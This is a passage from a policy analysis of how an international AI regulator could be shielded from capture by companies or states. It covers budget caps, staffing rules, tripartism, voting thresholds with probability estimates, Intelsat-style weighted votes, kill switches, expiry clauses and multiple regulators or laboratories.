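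A member that pays a large share of an organisation's budget can use that money to control it, even without persuading many other members. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, wanted to remove its director-general, José Bustani, and threatened to withhold its contribution. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but he didn't get his job back. A lower cap on each member's share of the budget, and a reserve large enough to cover two years without the biggest contributor, would make such threats less effective.

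A levy on AI chips could replace most national contributions. At 0.1% of $500 billion in annual sales, it would raise $500 million, and no single company or government could easily cut it off. But the regulator's income would rise with chip sales, so its managers would have a reason to avoid strict limits that might reduce those sales.

### Staff, openness and outsiders

A regulator could depend less on companies by hiring its own engineers and restricting where they work next. American law already makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. These measures address industry capture, but they wouldn't stop a government from pressuring its own citizens on the staff. Job restrictions also make recruitment harder. An engineer who could earn an extra $1 million a year at an AI company might lose $2 million through a two-year ban, and a regulator short of good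 engineers will miss violations.

The OPCW instead requires most staff to leave after seven years. This prevents a permanent bureaucracy, but at an AI regulator it could backfire, because every inspector would soon need another job and AI companies would be the obvious employers. Mehta would let companies' technical staff serve temporarily alongside government experts, but bar them from cases where they have a conflict of interest.

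Publishing its decisions would help the regulator resist capture by both companies and governments. If it published how long each application took, India could see whether its companies were waiting six months while American ones waited two weeks. Publishing everything would be dangerous, though. Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even research on defences against dangerous AI should stay confidential, because attackers could use it to design ways around those defences. The regulator could publish votes, dates and reasons but keep the technical evidence secret.

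Officials could then hide misconduct in the secret files, so staff would need a safe way to report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A whistleblower at an international body would also need protection from their own government, perhaps including asylum. Reporting to a few vetted investigators from several countries would be safer but slower than going to the press, and it would fail if the investigators were captured too.

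Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a more ambitious remedy, called tripartism, in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). It brings a public-interest group into the dealings between a regulator and a company. The group sees all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations, and has the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. A company then gains less by winning over an official, because the group can expose the deal or bring the case itself. The company might try to capture the group as well, so Ayres and Braithwaite would let rival groups compete for the group's place.

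The US Clean Air Act already lets citizens sue polluters, and since 1993 the World Bank's Inspection Panel has investigated complaints from people who say a Bank project has harmed them. AI governance is far behind. When the Security Council discussed AI in September 2026, company heads spoke but nobody from civil society did, according to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*. Brookings recommends that civil society help write standards, but that role would not necessarily include access to the regulator's files or a right to sue.

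Tripartism works best against capture by companies. It could also expose a government's interference if the groups came from several countries, since a group based in a dictatorship might be too frightened to complain. The main drawback is that more people would learn how to get a model to help with a weapon. Vetting them would reduce that risk but give whichever government did the vetting a way to exclude its critics. Lawsuits could also delay an urgent shutdown, unless the shutdown order stayed in force while the court considered it.

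### Fifteen governors

Suppose a regulator has 15 governors, each with an independent 20% chance of capture, and all the captured ones want the same thing. (In practice, one might serve a company and another a rival government, which would make them less dangerous.) Under majority voting, eight votes decide. The chance that at least eight governors are captured is about 0.4%, which is the sum of C(15, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(15 − *k*) for *k* from 8 to 15, where C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* governors from 15.

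A unanimity rule makes it almost impossible for captured governors to force a decision through, but it lets any one of them block action. If each of the 15 governors independently has a 20% chance of being captured, the chance that all are honest is 0.8¹⁵, or 3.5%, so the chance that at least one captured governor can block action is about 96%.

| Votes needed to act | Chance that captured governors can force a decision | Chance that they can block one |
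|---|---|---|
| 8 (majority) | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 0.01% | 6% |
| 12 (three-quarters, rounded up) | 0.0001% | 35% |
| 15 (unanimity) | Almost zero | 96% |

A high threshold therefore protects against abuse of the regulator's powers but makes the regulator easy to paralyse. It makes sense to set different thresholds for different decisions. Three governors might be enough to pause a suspicious training run for two weeks, while permanently closing a data centre might require ten. There is a 60% chance that at least three governors are captured, so somebody would probably misuse the short pauses. But a company could recover from losing two weeks, as long as the same governors couldn't keep renewing the pause.

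### Inspections that go ahead unless members object

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a vote to block a challenge inspection, rather than the usual vote to approve one. Any member can request an inspection, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The Council can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope.

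The council has 41 members, so stopping a challenge inspection takes 31 votes. In 2020 it adopted a decision against Syria over chemical weapons by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions, according to *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Those 29 votes would not have been enough to stop a challenge inspection, and were only one more than the two-thirds of the council, or 28 votes, that ordinary decisions need. FDD (2021), an American think tank, points out that countries that frequently abstain make the two-thirds threshold harder to reach. Under the rule for challenge inspections, an abstention instead helps the inspection go ahead.

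Letting any governor demand an inspection, and requiring 12 of the 15 governors to vote to stop it, is mainly a defence against capture by a state, because a government can't protect a secret site by winning over a few allies. The chance that captured governors would have 12 votes is about one in a million. If an inspection instead needed every governor's consent, the chance that they could block it would be 96%. The drawback is more abusive inspections. Any captured governor could demand a search of a rival's laboratory, and there is a 35% chance that at least four governors would be captured, leaving too few others to stop it.

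The rule also can't make anyone ask for an inspection. No government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, even though researchers had documented at least 336 chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, a figure cited in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020). An AI regulator could rely less on requests by choosing some sites at random, as the OPCW partly does for ordinary chemical plants. But random checks would cover only the data centres the regulator already knew about.

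### One state with many friends

The 0.4% chance of a captured majority assumes that the governors are independent, but a dominant state can put pressure on all of them at once. Suppose that four-fifths of the time no government is trying hard to control the council, and each governor has a 10% chance of capture. In the remaining fifth, a powerful country uses aid and threats on every governor, and each one's chance rises to 60%. Each governor's average chance of capture is still 20%. But the chance of a captured majority is now about 16%, nearly 40 times as high, because when one governor gives in, others probably have too. Requiring ten votes lowers this only to about 8%, whereas with independent governors the same rule would lower it to 0.01%.

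Secret ballots would make aid and threats less useful for winning votes, since the dominant state couldn't check how anyone had voted. They would also keep citizens from learning how their own government voted, which conflicts with publishing decisions. The OPCW uses open ballots.

Another approach is to openly give the dominant state more votes but limit what it can do with them. Governments set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank this way at the end of the Second World War, although developing countries later opposed weighted voting, as *lit review of some international organisations* recounts. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) suggests copying Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network.

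Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to how much they used the system. Under the interim agreements of 1964, the United States started with 60.1% of the votes, and a limit on newcomers' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed votes worth 12.5% of the total from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had failed to agree after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

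The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%, however much the country used the satellites. The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for a quick deal on favourable terms, and everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that if the American lead in AI were growing instead, the United States might be less willing to give up influence later. It also leaves open whether an international project to build AGI is a good idea.

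A more detailed plan, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to take most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. The other eight founders would hold a combined 15%, so all nine together would only just reach two-thirds. Companies could buy shares but couldn't vote. If they bought all 23% on offer, and those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have about 68% of the remaining votes, and the only real check on it would be that major decisions also need five other founders to agree.

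Votes also mean little if one country physically controls the computers. Forethought would therefore put half of the data centres outside the United States, give the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches, and split the encrypted model weights so that two-thirds of the founders had to agree to unlock them. These protections are stronger than any voting rule. But if each founder could use a kill switch alone, and each had an independent 20% chance of capture, there would be an 87% chance that at least one captured founder could use a switch for blackmail. And because the project itself would build AGI, anyone who overcame these protections would gain far more power than they would by capturing an inspectorate.

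### Expiry dates and the right to leave

An expiry date mostly guards against capture by a state and against lock-in. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally ran for 25 years, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Forethought proposes requiring members to replace their first agreement within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But by then the United States might have AI so powerful that it no longer needed to bargain. Other members would have more influence if the agreement expired before anyone finished building AGI.

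An expiry date would also help with Bostrom's worry that officials might keep extending a pause until it became permanent. But if countries expect the limits to end, they have a reason to stockpile chips and prepare to race. And if renewal required votes from ten of the 15 governors, six captured governors could end the regulator by withholding theirs. It might be safer to let only the most dangerous powers expire, such as permission to use force, and keep the inspections and the chip register.

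The right to leave protects countries from a regulator that a rival has captured, and the threat of departures may discourage the rival from trying. But the right to leave also helps a government that wants to race. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months' notice. Scher and colleagues propose long notice periods and the surrender of large clusters, which would make cheating harder but also trap honest members in a captured regulator.

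### Several regulators or several laboratories

Governments could also avoid creating a single body worth capturing. Mehta notes that banking has no global regulator; the Basel Committee sets international standards and national supervisors apply them. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering, and Brookings points out that countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted in financial markets. Since 1991, a joint agency of Argentina and Brazil has sent inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear sites. Belfield proposes having an international agency monitor national AI regulators and denying the best chips to any country without a certified regulator.

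Suppose a central regulator has a 20% chance of capture, and so does each of five national ones. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five are captured is only 0.03%, so national regulators offer much better protection against a single ruler controlling AI everywhere. But the chance that at least one is captured is 67%. If one captured regulator could let through a project that killed everyone, dividing the work could make extinction more likely. Shared inspectors who exposed half of the captured regulators would reduce the chance that at least one escaped notice to 41%. Exposure would still be useless unless other countries responded, for example by cutting off chips.

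The same problem arises when countries build AI together. Bengio proposed that a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies develop safe AI that can defend people against dangerous AI. Governments would provide most of the money, but neither they nor companies would run the laboratories. The laboratories would share discoveries with one another but keep many from the public, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. If one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of its system, the others would have AI of similar power. Canada has promised Bengio's own laboratory, LawZero, 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany has promised it 100 million euros, TVN24 reports, so it doesn't depend on a single government.

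More laboratories also mean more chances of an accident or a theft. If each of five laboratories had an independent 2% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one did would be almost 10%. The other four systems, even if well-behaved, could help only if defence were possible. They might stop a cyberattack but fail to stop a pathogen that had already spread.

Bengio later co-wrote a more centralised plan, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It proposes one partnership of middle powers with a few core facilities, fewer than one per member, so that each facility has enough talented researchers. Appointed leaders would run the partnership under the members' oversight, without the long search for consensus that slowed some earlier international projects. Abecassis and colleagues are mainly worried about dependence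 on the United States and China. By their figures, the other G7 countries had computing power equal to 79,000 H100s in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000.

A successful partnership would make it harder for either superpower to set the rules alone. But a partnership run by a few leaders who are free to act quickly might be easier to capture than a network of independent laboratories. It would also add a competitor to the race, which raises the risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Abecassis and colleagues hope instead that having to compete with the partnership for researchers would push other developers to behave more responsibly.

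### How much protection to give up

In the earlier model, the extinction risk is 10% without a regulator and 5% with one, and the chance of capture is 20%. Suppose a set of safeguards halves the chance of capture but causes delays and leaks that raise the extinction risk with the regulator to 7%. If a captured future is worth 0.9, the safeguards lower the expected value from 0.931 to 0.921. If a captured future is worth only 0.5, they raise the expected value from 0.855 to 0.884, which is still below the 0.90 from having no regulator.

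Someone who expects capture to be mild or temporary should therefore insist only on safeguards that add little extinction risk. In this example, halving the chance of capture is worth it only if the extinction risk stays below about 6%. Limits on each country's contribution, published voting records and a one-year ban on joining an inspected company would probably keep it below that level, because they hardly slow inspections. Unanimity, easy withdrawal and wide access to secret files would probably push it above 6%.

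Someone who puts the value of a captured future at 0.5 needs strong safeguards but can accept little added extinction risk from them. Even if the chance of capture falls to 10%, the regulator is better than no regulator only if the extinction risk stays below about 5.3%. The delays, leaks and missed violations that the safeguards cause can therefore add no more than about 0.3 percentage points to that risk in total.
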